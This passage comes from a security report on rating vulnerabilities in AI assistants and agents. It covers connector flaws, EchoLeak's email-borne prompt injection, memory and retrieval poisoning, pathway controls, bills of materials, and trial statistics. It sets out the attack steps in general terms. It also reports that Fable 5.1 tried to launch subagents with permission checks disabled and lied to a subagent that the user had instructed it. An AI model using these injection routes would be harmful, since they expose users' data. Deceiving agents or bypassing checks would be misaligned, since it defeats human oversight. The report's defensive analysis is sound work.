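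In July 2025, the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in mcp-remote that let a malicious server run commands on the computer of anyone who connected to it. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 had the flaw, and version 0.1.16 fixed it. JFrog's advisory described two ways a user could be at risk: connecting to a server that an attacker ran or had taken over, or connecting without encryption on a local network where an attacker could interfere with the traffic. The consequences also depended on the operating system.

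| Deployment with a vulnerable version | What an attacker could do | Published CVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| Connects to an attacker's server from Windows | Run any command, with full control over its options | 9.6 |
| Connects to an attacker's server from macOS or Linux | Start programs, with limited control over their options | 9.6 |
| Connects without encryption on a local network | The same, if the attacker is on that network | 9.6 |
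| Connects only to trusted servers, with encryption | Nothing, unless someone takes over a trusted server | 9.6 |

The score is correct for the first row because a base score assumes the worst case. It rates the attack as easy, possible over a network and requiring no account, though the user has to connect for it to work. The organisation has to make any adjustment for the other rows itself, which requires knowing which servers each deployment connects to. A list of installed packages would show where the vulnerable version is installed, but not whether a deployment belongs in the first row or the last.

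If an employee's assistant uses mcp-remote only for a read-only calendar, an attacker who exploits this flaw can still do whatever the employee's account can do on that computer. The attack doesn't involve the model or the calendar tool, and no approval request appears because the model hasn't initiated any action. A record of the four properties would make the assistant look nearly harmless, because it would show one tool, no write access and one person's permissions. For flaws like this one, the inventory also needs the connector's name and version, and the account and machine it runs on.

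### Why tool ratings go out of date

A record of a system's tools can become wrong while the model version stays the same, most simply when someone adds a connector. If the company lets the help bot look up customers' orders, the bot's low impact rating is immediately out of date, even though its name, vendor and purpose haven't changed.

An AI system's permissions can also grow without any change to the system itself. If an employee moves to payroll and gains access to salary files, a mail assistant that uses the employee's permissions gains access too. The person granting the access is thinking about the employee and has no reason to open the AI inventory.

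Vendors also change approval rules. In July 2026, Anthropic described auto mode as available in some products. By September it was the default in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In auto mode a program decides which actions to block, so a customer whose inventory relied on the earlier default would have to check whether a person, a program or nobody now approves each command. The change may well make some deployments safer, particularly where developers had been approving everything without reading it, but it makes the old inventory entry unreliable.

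Changes are hardest to record when one agent starts another. If the coding agent can hand work to a testing agent that has access to a live database, the database belongs in the coding agent's record too. The second agent may not have the same restrictions as the first. In under 0.001% of monitored completions, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1, running in auto mode, planned to start other agents with their permission checks turned off. In another case, an agent that Fable 5.1 had started refused to post a code review without the user's own instruction. Fable 5.1 then started a new agent and falsely told it that the user was speaking. Auto mode blocked that command and one of the attempts to turn off permission checks.

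Release figures give some idea of how quickly agents change. VPNCentral's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* describes an April 2026 survey of 53 open agent projects, 28 of them coding agents. Seven released new versions at least daily. A company that installed every release of such a project and reviewed its inventory quarterly would go through about 90 versions between reviews. Most of those releases probably don't change tools or permissions, so the number of releases is an upper bound on how many do. It also excludes connectors that users add and permissions that administrators grant. To measure those, a company would have to compare its own deployments' settings from month to month.

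Agents can assemble tools, connectors and other agents while they run, according to VPNCentral's account of the same survey report. For such a system, a list of every tool the software allows it to load is more useful than a list of the tools it had on the day of the review. If nothing restricts what it can load, the record should show that.

### Would a worst-case rating be enough?

A company might argue that it could skip this detail by rating each deployment by the worst thing any of its tools could do and applying that rating to every flaw. The coding agent can run commands with a developer's permissions, so every flaw in it would be rated high-impact.

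This has real advantages. It is quick, it doesn't depend on an analyst correctly guessing how an attack will develop, and small changes to the tools won't affect it. For a flaw that gives an attacker full control of the agent, it is also the right answer. The trouble comes with flaws that give an attacker less. Suppose four are disclosed in the same week:

| Flaw | Worst-case impact | Impact through what the flaw can reach |
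|---|---|---|
| Injected text makes the coding agent run commands | High | High |
| The coding agent's file search reveals the names of files outside the project | High | Low, unless the names are themselves sensitive |
| A malformed package stops the coding agent until someone restarts it | High | Low |
| The help bot shows visitors parts of each other's conversations | Low | Moderate or high, depending on what visitors type |

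Under the worst-case rating, all three coding agent flaws rank equally, and the restart ranks above a leak of customers' conversations. AIVSS has a similar problem, as its scores for the coding agent showed.

The last row also shows that the method can still underrate a deployment. The help bot has no tools, so a worst case based on tools misses the conversations that its own software stores. The assistant with the read-only calendar is also underrated, because its worst tool is far less dangerous than the flaw in its connector. To avoid underrating, the worst case would have to cover everything that the deployment's software, accounts and machines could reach. Nearly every assistant on an employee's computer would then get a high rating, so the ratings would distinguish even less between deployments.

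The worst case works better as a starting point. An analyst can assume it when a flaw is announced, then lower the impact if the disclosure identifies the tools the attack needs and the company's records show that the deployment lacks or restricts them. If attackers are already using the flaw and the records are poor, it makes sense to act on the high rating first. The extra analysis is unnecessary when a single update fixes all of an agent's flaws, because the team doesn't need to rank them.

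## When does the score depend on the data that reaches the system?

An attacker can misuse a model's tools through prompt injection only if the attacker's text reaches the model, but the attacker doesn't need a connection to the system. The mail assistant could run entirely on the company's internal network and still read strangers' email. CISA's exposure tag doesn't record this route because the tag depends on a routable IP address.

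No network scan can find out who is able to write the text that a model reads. Someone has to list the model's sources and ask who can add to each one:

| Source | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Staff mailboxes | Anyone who has an employee's email address |
| Shared documents | Staff, and any outsider with permission to edit |
| Web pages | Whoever runs the site, and often anyone who can post a comment |
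| Bug reports | Customers |
| The company's help pages | The company's own writers |

FedRAMP asks whether a flaw is reachable over the internet. This comes closer to accounting for the data that reaches the system, since email travels over the internet, but FedRAMP doesn't specify in its notice whether a message that a model reads would count.

An assistant that reads the web can also encounter instructions that nobody aimed at its owner. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) looked for injected instructions in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and in data from two services that scan the internet. The services supplied 3,346 page snapshots with at least one sign of an injection, and the researchers then checked the candidates to remove false alarms.

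### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger's email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data, a flaw they named EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the attacker only needed to be able to send content, such as an email, to the organisation. The attacker had no account or other inside access, and couldn't ask Copilot anything because only signed-in employees could use it.

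In general terms, the attack had four steps:

1. The outsider sent an email containing instructions that looked like ordinary business text.
2. An employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched the employee's mail and files, and retrieved the outsider's email along with internal material.
3. The model followed the email's instructions and put confidential text into the web address of an image in its answer.
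4. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the text to the outsider.

This attack used the picture trick described earlier against a product with defences. Microsoft filtered incoming text for injections, removed outside links from answers and limited the sites that images could come from. The researchers got past all three. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer didn't show where the instructions had come from.

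According to *EchoLeak*, a page from Aim Labs' research team, the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context during the conversation, including the chat history and any email or documents it had fetched. Organisations using the default settings were very likely at risk. They could have blocked this route before anyone knew of the flaw by configuring Copilot to ignore external email.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers before the flaw became public on 11 June. According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), the company first tried to fix it in April, found related problems in May, and took about five months in all. Microsoft said that the flaw had not affected any customers and that customers did not need to do anything. Nobody has reported an attack that used it.

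### Two scores and no version

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) brings together the public entries for EchoLeak:

| Entry | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 base score | 9.3, critical | Microsoft |
| CVSS 3.1 base score | 7.5, high | National Vulnerability Database |
| Affected version | A dash | Microsoft |
| Type of product | Exclusively a hosted service | Microsoft |
| Exploitation | None | CISA |
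| Automatable | Yes | CISA |
| Technical impact | Total | CISA |

The earlier CVSS example for the mail assistant used Microsoft's vector. NVD scored two metrics differently. It left the scope unchanged, which accounts for 1.1 points of the difference in score, and recorded no damage to integrity, which accounts for the other 0.7. The entries don't include reasons, but the disagreement over scope probably comes from the earlier question of whether an assistant and the data it opens are one system.

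Both scorers decided that the attack needed no user action, although an employee had to ask Copilot something. A year later, however, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gave another Copilot flaw a score of 6.5, with the same vector as NVD's for EchoLeak except that a user has to act. Microsoft doesn't explain what action the user has to take, so a deployer can't tell whether the two attacks really differ. Microsoft also rates the newer flaw "critical" on its own severity scale, while CVSS classes 6.5 as medium, so a team's queue would look quite different depending on which label it sorted by.

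The dash in place of a version is reasonable for a hosted service, but other databases handled the missing version badly. PT Security's *PT-2025-25212* (2025) lists versions before the May 2025 fix as affected and advises customers to make sure they have updated, so a customer relying on it would search for an update that doesn't exist. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) displays a notice that no vendor fix or workaround is available, which might lead a customer to think the flaw was still open.

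Automated estimates can mislead in the same way. GCVE's copy shows an EPSS estimate of about 7% for EchoLeak in November 2026, higher than for 94% of flaws, although Microsoft had fixed the flaw 18 months earlier. A team that sorted its queue by EPSS would find EchoLeak near the top, even though there would be nothing to install.

### One tag, 57 days

CISA's entries for EchoLeak fit its federal deadline table, described earlier, and the flaw isn't in the KEV catalog. This is only an illustration. The directive is a year newer than EchoLeak, and customers had nothing to patch. But a similar flaw in an assistant that an agency ran on its own servers could have the same entries:

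| Technical impact | Deadline if tagged as exposed | Deadline if not |
|---|---|---|
| Total, as now recorded | 3 days | 60 days |
| Partial, as first recorded | 14 days | 60 days |

The difference in the tag alone changes the deadline by 57 days, although the attack arrives by email and works equally well in both cases. The tag would be a good guide if the flaw were in the assistant's sign-in page. The deadlines are maximums, so an agency that understood the difference could act sooner, but nothing in the four answers would prompt it to.

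The second row reflects CISA's change of rating from partial to total impact. OpenCVE's history shows that CISA recorded a partial impact on 11 June 2025, and GCVE dates the current entry to 14 June. CERT/CC defines total impact as full control of the software or disclosure of all the information on the system. EchoLeak could expose whatever Copilot had retrieved for one conversation, which is less than everything the company stores. Whether that counts as total impact depends, as with scope, on where the analyst thinks the system ends. Here, the change shortens the deadline only for exposed systems.

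### Three conditions for data theft

The software developer Simon Willison offers a more useful test for this kind of flaw in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can steal data through an AI system that has access to private data, reads content from untrusted sources, and can send information out. All three conditions must hold. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), Willison treats EchoLeak as another example of this pattern, after similar flaws in a dozen or so products.

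The company's three deployments meet the conditions to different degrees:

| Deployment | Private data | Strangers' text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help bot | No; its help pages are public | Yes; visitors type it | Yes; the visitor reads the answer |
| Mail assistant | Yes | Yes, in email | Yes, if its window loads outside images or an employee sends a draft unread |
| Coding agent | Yes; source code and credentials | Yes, in bug reports and packages | Yes, unless the network blocks its commands |

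The help bot is safe from this kind of theft only because it has no private data to reveal. An attacker who is also the user needs no hidden way to send data out, because the bot's answer appears on their own screen. If the bot could look up customers' orders, all the conditions for this kind of theft would be met.

The test is useful for scoring because one change to a pathway can lower the scores of many flaws at once. Suppose the company stops the mail assistant's window from loading outside images, and its software removes outside links and confidential text from drafts. The next month, researchers disclose three new ways to word an injection so that the model obeys it, each of which could have leaked confidential mail before the change. The analyst can lower the confidentiality damage for all three without finding out which ones work on the model, provided that the mail has no other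 way out.

Removing any of the three conditions would stop the theft, but some changes would limit the assistant more than others. Without access to private mail, it could do little of its job. Blocking strangers' email would also prevent other harm, such as false summaries, but employees often need help with that email. Blocking the route by which data leaves usually limits the assistant least, and Willison found that vendors mostly fixed such flaws this way.

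However, it is hard to be sure that every route for data to leave the system is closed. Any tool that can request a web page, load an image or offer a link may provide one. Microsoft had restricted Copilot's links and images but missed a route. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's research agent when connected to a user's Gmail. An email led the agent to visit a web address that contained data from the inbox, and the researchers reported that this worked every time in repeated tests. The request came from the vendor's servers, so a block on the deploying company's network wouldn't have stopped it, and that company's logs might not have shown it.

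The conditions also apply only to theft. *Divide and Inject* (2026) tested attacks that split an instruction into fragments for an agent to reassemble. Averaged over the attackers' goals, attacks succeeded 69.8% of the time in email, 59.3% in the code-sharing service GitHub and 55.0% in the chat service Slack. Stealing data through email had the highest success rate of any combination of goal and source, at 79.4%. But attacks that deleted data succeeded 73.0% of the time in GitHub. An attacker who only wants to destroy data doesn't need a way to send it out, so blocking outbound data shouldn't lower the score of a flaw that allows deletion.

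Those figures don't justify a standard adjustment for each source either. The order changes with the attacker's goal, and the three services differ in their tasks as well as in the source of their text.

### Text that stays in the system

So far the attacker's text has arrived in a message that the model reads once. Many deployments also store text and reuse it later, which makes the pathway harder to describe.

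A common example is a shared search index, a searchable copy of documents that the software prepares in advance so that it can find relevant ones quickly. If the whole company uses one index, a document that one employee accepts from a supplier can reach the model when someone in another department asks a question. Each user's exposure then depends on what everyone else adds. Text can also lose the record of where it came from. If the mail assistant summarises a stranger's email and an employee saves the summary in a shared folder, the coding agent may later read it as an internal document.

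Getting text into an index doesn't guarantee that a model will read it. The software typically converts the question and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieves the few documents that match the question most closely. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 standard document collections and found that ordinary malicious text was never retrieved for natural questions, because genuine documents matched better. Many earlier experiments skipped retrieval and gave the text directly to the model, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often an attack would work against a large document store.

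A large index doesn't protect against an attacker who prepares for it. Chang and colleagues tuned a single planted item to match an expected question, and the software retrieved it almost every time across eight embedding models. The attack cost as little as $0.21 per question and didn't require seeing the other documents. In a test with several agents working together, one tuned email led GPT-4o to leak login keys in over 80% of trials. An analyst could reasonably treat a large index as protection against careless or untargeted attacks, but not against someone who can guess what employees will ask.

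Outside content can have a longer-lasting effect on assistants that save facts about a user, or notes on their own work, and read them in later sessions. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that such content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories about a user. The assistants could then act on them after the original content was gone. Instructions telling the model to be careful gave inconsistent protection.

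The score depends heavily on how the deployment handles memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. In both, an instruction stored in one session affected later sessions with no further action by the attacker. Hermes was much more vulnerable, partly because it loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. According to the study, agents that write and retrieve memories more freely are easier to poison.

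Storing a malicious memory is also easier than getting the agent to act on it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested memory systems that already held long, harmless conversation histories. Four stored the malicious entries more than 95% of the time, while a fifth, Mem0, did so less than half the time. A-MEM, one of the four, had a storage rate of 97.6%, but a retrieval rate of 38.0% and an attack success rate of 8.1%. Every system retrieved malicious entries less successfully than in tests without the histories, because those entries had to compete with harmless ones.

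*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found a similar gap. In one test, the agent stored about 99% of malicious entries, but almost none affected its answers when it retrieved only three memories at a time. Attacks succeeded more often as the number of retrieved memories rose towards ten. A new deployment with an empty memory may therefore be at greater risk than an old one. The number of memories retrieved can also change the risk considerably, though few inventories would record it.

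Stored text also affects what counts as a fix. If the company stops outside email from reaching the mail assistant in May, the assistant can still act on a memory it saved from one in April. Before lowering the score, staff would have to find and remove any text stored from outside email before the block, which is difficult if the software doesn't record where each memory came from.

### How well do pathway controls work?

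The strongest evidence for controlling how data leaves the system comes from tests that assume the model has already failed to resist an attack. *Bounded Agents* (2026) used the public benchmark AgentDojo and inserted the attacker's chosen action directly into the agent's work. Without protection, the data theft attacks listed in its results succeeded 90% to 100% of the time. With limits on what the agent's actions could do, none succeeded in any of the benchmark's four settings.

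That result is more useful for a rating on file than a low success rate for prompt injection, because it doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists attack. But the benchmark has a fixed set of tools, so its designers know every way data can leave the system, whereas EchoLeak used a route that Microsoft had overlooked.

Controls on pathways can also stop legitimate work. Information-flow control labels data according to where it came from and blocks some uses of it, for example by not letting text from a stranger's email determine where a payment goes. *SPA* (2026) combined this with an agent that plans its actions first:

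| *SPA*, in its most useful setting | Without information-flow control | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in 949 runs | 4 | 0 |
| Tasks completed when there was no attack | 53.0% | 29.0% |

With the control on, about 53% of trials stopped at a failed check, typically because the plan used untrusted text in a more trusted tool. The planning design had already prevented nearly all the attacks, so the control stopped four more but also prevented almost half the useful work. A company might accept that for a system that makes payments, but it would probably switch the control off for a mail assistant, and the inventory would then be wrong unless someone updated it.

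Some attacks break none of the rules that information-flow control enforces. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes an injection that makes an assistant recommend a particular place to a traveller. The control permits this because the injection moves no private data and doesn't change which tools the assistant uses. It also permits an injection that creates a calendar entry with no other participants, since that leaks nothing. These examples are mostly harmless, but the same gap would let a stranger's email put a false statement in a summary. An analyst who credits a deployment with information-flow control should lower the confidentiality damage but leave the integrity damage unchanged unless something else protects integrity.

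### Can CVSS express a pathway?

CVSS has no metric for the source of the attacker's text. The closest metric, attack vector, hardly distinguishes one prompt injection from another. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) scored eight types of prompt injection under CVSS 3.1. All eight had "network" as the attack vector and needed no account. Their scores ranged from 5.9 to 9.3 because of differences in other metrics, such as complexity and user interaction.

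An analyst can record some changes to a pathway indirectly, through the modified metrics. Starting from Microsoft's vector for EchoLeak, this is how the score for a comparable flaw in the mail assistant would change under version 3.1:

| Change to the mail assistant | Modified metric | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9.3 |
| The sign-in page moves to the internal network, but outside email still arrives | None | 9.3 |
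| Only staff with accounts can supply text to the model | Privileges required: low | 8.5 |
| The model can open only mail and files of little sensitivity | Confidentiality damage: low | 7.2 |
| Every way out is closed | Confidentiality damage: none | 5.8 |

The second row is correct, and it avoids the mistake that the exposure tag would cause. The third is less satisfactory. Shutting out every stranger leaves only dishonest or compromised employees as attackers, a far smaller group, yet the score falls by less than a point and the flaw is still rated high. The score falls much further in the last row, but that reduction is justified only if someone has checked the exits. The remaining 5.8 reflects damage to integrity, which a closed exit doesn't prevent.

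CVSS 4.0 adds a metric called attack requirements, which shows whether an attack depends on particular conditions in the deployment. It would apply to a flaw that works only when an assistant reads outside email. But the metric can only be "none" or "present", so two flaws that depend on different pathways can get the same value.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) scores whole attack routes instead of single flaws. It draws a tree of the steps an attacker could take against a medical AI system, for instance to alter its recommendations or obtain patients' records. Direct and indirect prompt injection are separate branches, so such a tree can show that blocking outside documents removes the indirect branch but leaves the direct one open. Each step also gets a value from CVSS's measures of how easy an attack is. These values are rougher than the tree's structure because the researchers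 took them from published CVEs that they chose to represent each step. A company using the method would have to choose CVEs for its own system, and its analysts might not pick the same ones.

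## How can a new flaw be scored from records that are kept current?

An inventory that staff review every few months falls behind when models, tools and data sources change between reviews. Newer kinds of record can keep up better because software produces much of their content. They could fill many of the gaps in OMB's form:

| Field | Use in scoring | Who can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Component name and version | Finds deployments that contain the affected software | The vendor, or the company's own build tools |
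| Model name, version and hash | Identifies the model | The model's developer or the product's vendor |
| Data flow | Shows where outside text can enter and leave | The vendor for built-in routes, the deployer for the rest |
| Permitted tools and approvals | Limits what an attacker could make the system do | The deployer |
| Status of a flaw in a product | Rules out products that the flaw doesn't affect | The vendor |
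| Agents and connectors found by a scan | Finds systems missing from the inventory | Discovery tools that the deployer runs |

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, the components inside those, and so on. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 partners, recommends a new SBOM for every release. The list should be complete enough for a company to rule out a flaw when the affected component isn't on it. An SBOM's authors should state what they don't know or won't disclose, because readers could otherwise assume that an unlisted component isn't in the program.

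Keeping records current is harder for hosted services. CISA notes that cloud software changes so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the vendor and the customer.

An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the list. CISA's document adds no fields for AI and refers readers to a May publication by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which lists minimum elements for AI systems. These elements include each model's version and its hash, a short code calculated from the model file that changes if the file is altered. A company that runs a downloaded model can check the hash itself, but a customer of a hosted model can't, because it never has the file.

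The G7 list also includes data flow between components, outside services and other agents, which OMB's form lacks. It has a field for security controls such as prompt injection filters too. The group considered a field for a system's autonomy, which it said could help assess the impact of a compromise, but left it out because countries may handle autonomy differently. The list has no separate field for permissions either, so a record could follow the guidance and still not show that the coding agent can run commands. The guidance is also voluntary.

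Most SBOMs use one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. The SPDX profile for AI covers a model's architecture, training, performance and dependencies, and a separate profile covers datasets. SPDX (2026) published the first release candidate for version 3.1 in January, for testing only. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes updates to the AI, dataset and security profiles and new profiles for services and operations.

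CycloneDX 1.7, which became Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), already covers machine learning models and vulnerabilities. CycloneDX planned to release version 2.0 in autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. The new version can record which tools an agent may call and where a person must approve an action. It can separately record what the agent has done. Comparing the two records could reveal cases like the earlier one in which a model fetched web pages from the command line although its instructions forbade it.

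### How complete are these records?

A format can have a field that hardly anyone fills in. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an OWASP tool to generate records for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. All the models had more than 100 downloads. The average record scored 54 out of 100 for completeness:

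| Field | Share of records that had it |
|---|---|
| Model version | 100% |
| Training or reference datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Type of autonomy | 0% |

Even a filled field may be useless. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. The tool may have caused some gaps by missing information that the developer had published elsewhere.

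These records also describe models before anyone deploys them. A developer who publishes a model can't know whether a customer will connect it to a mailbox, so the deployer has to add the tools, permissions and data sources to the record.

Few organisations seem to keep such records. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes adoption as limited and attributes this to low awareness, immature tools and the manual work of keeping records up to date. It cites a survey in which only about half the respondents were familiar with SBOMs. CycloneDX counts more than 300 tools that use its format, but that doesn't show how many organisations have current records.

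The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027 (Trent, 2026, *SBOMs Under Pressure*), will require manufacturers to include an SBOM in a product's technical documentation, but it doesn't guarantee that customers will receive the list. Trent also warns that AI coding assistants add code and dependencies that never appear in an ordinary SBOM. Similarly, the coding agent downloads packages as it works, so a list made when the vendor released the agent can't include them.

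### Statements that a flaw does or doesn't affect a product

A product can contain a vulnerable component without being vulnerable itself. Vendors can report this in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement. According to *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025), the statement identifies a product and a flaw and gives the flaw's status in that product. The usual statuses are "affected", "not affected", "fixed" and "under investigation".

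These statements could save a lot of work. In *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026), experts examined 75 cases in which an open-source project depended on a component with a known flaw. The flaw affected the project in only 22 cases (29.3%). In another 38, the project could not run the vulnerable code. The affected share may differ elsewhere, because the researchers chose popular projects and looked for code changes that mentioned a CVE.

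A vendor's "not affected" statement describes the product as shipped, so it may not hold for an agent. The vendor may consider a library safe because the product never calls the faulty function. But if the library is installed where the coding agent works, the agent could write a program that calls that function. The same statement would be much more convincing for the help bot, which can't run code.

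VEX is also little help with flaws that come from a customer's own connections. A VEX statement can describe a flaw without a CVE number, but the mail assistant's vendor may not know which document stores the company has connected or who can write to them.

Customers often have to take a vendor's statement on trust. Version 2.0 of CycloneDX will let vendors attach their method, evidence and degree of confidence, and will let an independent assessor record a different conclusion in the same document. It will also replace a yes or no on exploitability with eight levels, ranging from the component merely being present to attackers already exploiting the flaw.

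Adoption of VEX may depend on automation. Open-source maintainers who took part in *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) supported VEX if software could produce the statements as part of their normal process. Some thought it was redundant because scanners already report vulnerabilities. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require VEX.

### Finding agents and connectors automatically

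SBOMs and VEX statements don't help with an agent that nobody has recorded. Some security products now search for agents, their tools and the MCP servers they connect to. ServiceNow's *Exploring AI Security Exposure Management* describes one product that imports AI inventory data from other companies' tools into a customer's main asset database, then matches known model flaws to the models listed there. The product also imports configuration problems found in platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio.

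This kind of discovery finds only what the connected tools can detect. It may miss an employee's personal chatbot account or an agent on a developer's laptop, and ServiceNow's documentation gives no figure for how much the product misses.

The product can also postpone work on a finding when it detects a guardrail, such as a filter that blocks sensitive text, and can apply the same exception to later findings. This could save time, but such safeguards worked unevenly in the coding tests described earlier. Before postponing a repair, staff should test the guardrail against that flaw and set a date to retest it.

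### Six steps from records to a score

No standard combines these records into one scoring method. The procedure below combines the methods covered so far, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | Question | Main record | Reuses a rating on file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Does the deployment contain the affected part, in an affected version? | Bill of materials, VEX, logs of which model answered | No |
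| Arrival | Can the attacker's input reach that part? | Network scan, list of data sources and who can write to them | Exposure, if the attack uses the route that was rated |
| Action | Can the system carry out the harmful act? | Tools, permissions, ways for data to leave | No |
| Impact | How much harm would the act do? | Sensitivity of data, importance of the service | Impact, if it describes the same kind of harm |
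| Test | Does the attack work on this deployment? | Results from a safe copy | No |
| Expiry | What change would make the answer wrong? | Change log, review date | No |

The questions about presence, arrival and action determine whether the flaw matters in this deployment. If staff can show that the answer to any of them is no, they can record the reason and skip to expiry. If they don't know the answer, they should assume yes, as CVSS 4.0 assumes the worst when information is missing.

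If all three answers are yes, the impact rating sets the urgency. High impact means acting now, moderate impact means acting soon, and low impact means waiting for a routine update. Known attacks raise the urgency by one level, and official deadlines still apply.

If the company removes a tool, blocks a data source or switches to another model instead of installing a patch, it should repeat the steps.

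### Three flaws in three deployments

Suppose researchers disclose three flaws from the earlier examples in the same week, and nobody has seen attackers use them. The flaws are the one that allows commands to be run in the help bot's web program, the word pattern that affects one model version, and the loading of outside images, which can leak private text.

All three deployments run the affected model version. The help bot's window also loads outside images, and its server stores passwords for other company systems. Before any testing, the steps give these results:

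| Deployment | Web program | Word pattern | Outside images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help bot | Act now: any visitor can reach it, and the server holds passwords | Routine: visitors can type the pattern, but the bot has no tools or secrets | No action: the bot has no private text to send |
| Mail assistant | No action: it doesn't contain the program | Act now: strangers can email the pattern, and images can carry mail out | Act now: the same email route and way out are open |
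| Coding agent | No action: it doesn't contain the program | Act now: the pattern can arrive in a bug report, and the agent runs commands | No action: it has no window that loads images |

A simpler method would use only the public base score and the impact rating on file. Suppose the base scores are 9.8 for the web program, 5.0 for the word pattern and 9.3 for outside images, and a low impact rating halves the score:

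| Deployment | Web program | Word pattern | Outside images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help bot (low impact) | 4.9 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Mail assistant (high impact) | 9.8 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| Coding agent (high impact) | 9.8 | 5.0 | 9.3 |

The two highest scores go to deployments that don't contain the web program. The help bot, which does contain it, ranks only seventh out of nine. Most teams would check for the program first, which would remove the false entries at the top. Even then, the help bot's server flaw would rank below the word pattern in the other two deployments and barely above its own harmless image setting.

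Halving the score is arbitrary, but a smaller reduction doesn't solve the problem. If a low rating removed only a quarter of the score, the server flaw would rise to 7.4 and the harmless image setting to 7.0, and both would overtake the word pattern in the other deployments.

After the six steps, four results are tied at "act now", so the company still has to choose where to start. Blocking outside images in the mail assistant is a good start because it fixes the image flaw and removes one route the word-pattern attack could use to send data out. If the software also removes outside links and confidential text from drafts, and no other route remains, the main harm left from the word pattern is a false summary. If the company rates that harm as moderate, the word-pattern result drops to "act soon".

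"No action" applies only to the flaw being scored. The coding agent doesn't load images, but an attacker who controls it could send data out by running a command, and that weakness needs its own entry.

### Testing a flaw that works only sometimes

A test can confirm that an attack works, or show that a repair has stopped it. Staff should use a copy of the deployment with the same model, settings and tools but invented data, so that a successful attack does no harm. A version check and one safe test may be enough for the web program, but the word pattern needs repeated trials.

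One success proves that the attack can work. Failures prove much less. If the attack has a success rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate still reasonably consistent with n clean trials:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

A real attacker can also try more than once. The last column shows the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts if the true rate is at the upper bound:

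| Clean trials | Upper bound on success rate | Chance of a success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | More than 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A hundred clean trials are therefore weak grounds for ignoring the word pattern in the coding agent, since a stranger could easily file 50 bug reports. The true rate may be far below 3%, but 100 trials are too few to show that.

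The calculation also assumes the trials resemble real attacks. Repeating one message 100 times in the same setting reveals little about other wordings or tasks. Varying the wording and the task makes the test more useful, but an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after each failure, can still find wordings the team never tried.

In the coding tests of Sonnet 5 described earlier, the older automated attacker succeeded in 0.3% of attempts and the stronger one in 19.47%. At an average rate of 0.3%, 100 independent trials would all fail about three quarters of the time. A team that used the older attacker and saw no successes would report an upper bound of 3%, less than a sixth of the stronger attacker's success rate.

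Testing the software around the model can give firmer evidence. Staff can submit the harmful request directly to that software, much as the *Bounded Agents* tests did, and check whether it refuses. A fixed rule should refuse the same request every time, so a few tests can show that it blocks that request, but not that it blocks every similar one.

For this reason, clean trials against a model can't justify "no action" the way a missing tool or a closed route can. At most, they might justify waiting a few days for a better repair if nobody is known to be using the flaw.

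### When to score again

A result should expire when one of the facts behind it changes. Staff often need to repeat only some of the steps:

| Event | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|
| The vendor releases a new version of the software | Presence, test |
| The provider changes the model, its fallback or its default settings | Presence, test; also impact, if the model can do more |
| Someone adds a tool or connector | All |
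| An account gains permissions, or an approval rule changes | Action, impact |
| New people can write to a source the model reads | Arrival |
| The data becomes more sensitive | Impact |
| Someone changes or removes a safeguard | Arrival, action, test |
| Researchers publish a new form of the attack | Arrival, action, test |
| Attackers start using the flaw | Urgency; also check for a break-in |

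Some of these changes can happen without the company noticing, so each result also needs an end date. A result that depends on how a hosted model behaves should expire early. Fable 5.1, for example, was Anthropic's current version for only about ten weeks. A result that depends on the help bot having no tools can last longer if nobody can add a tool without notifying the security team.

### Scoring a whole attack path

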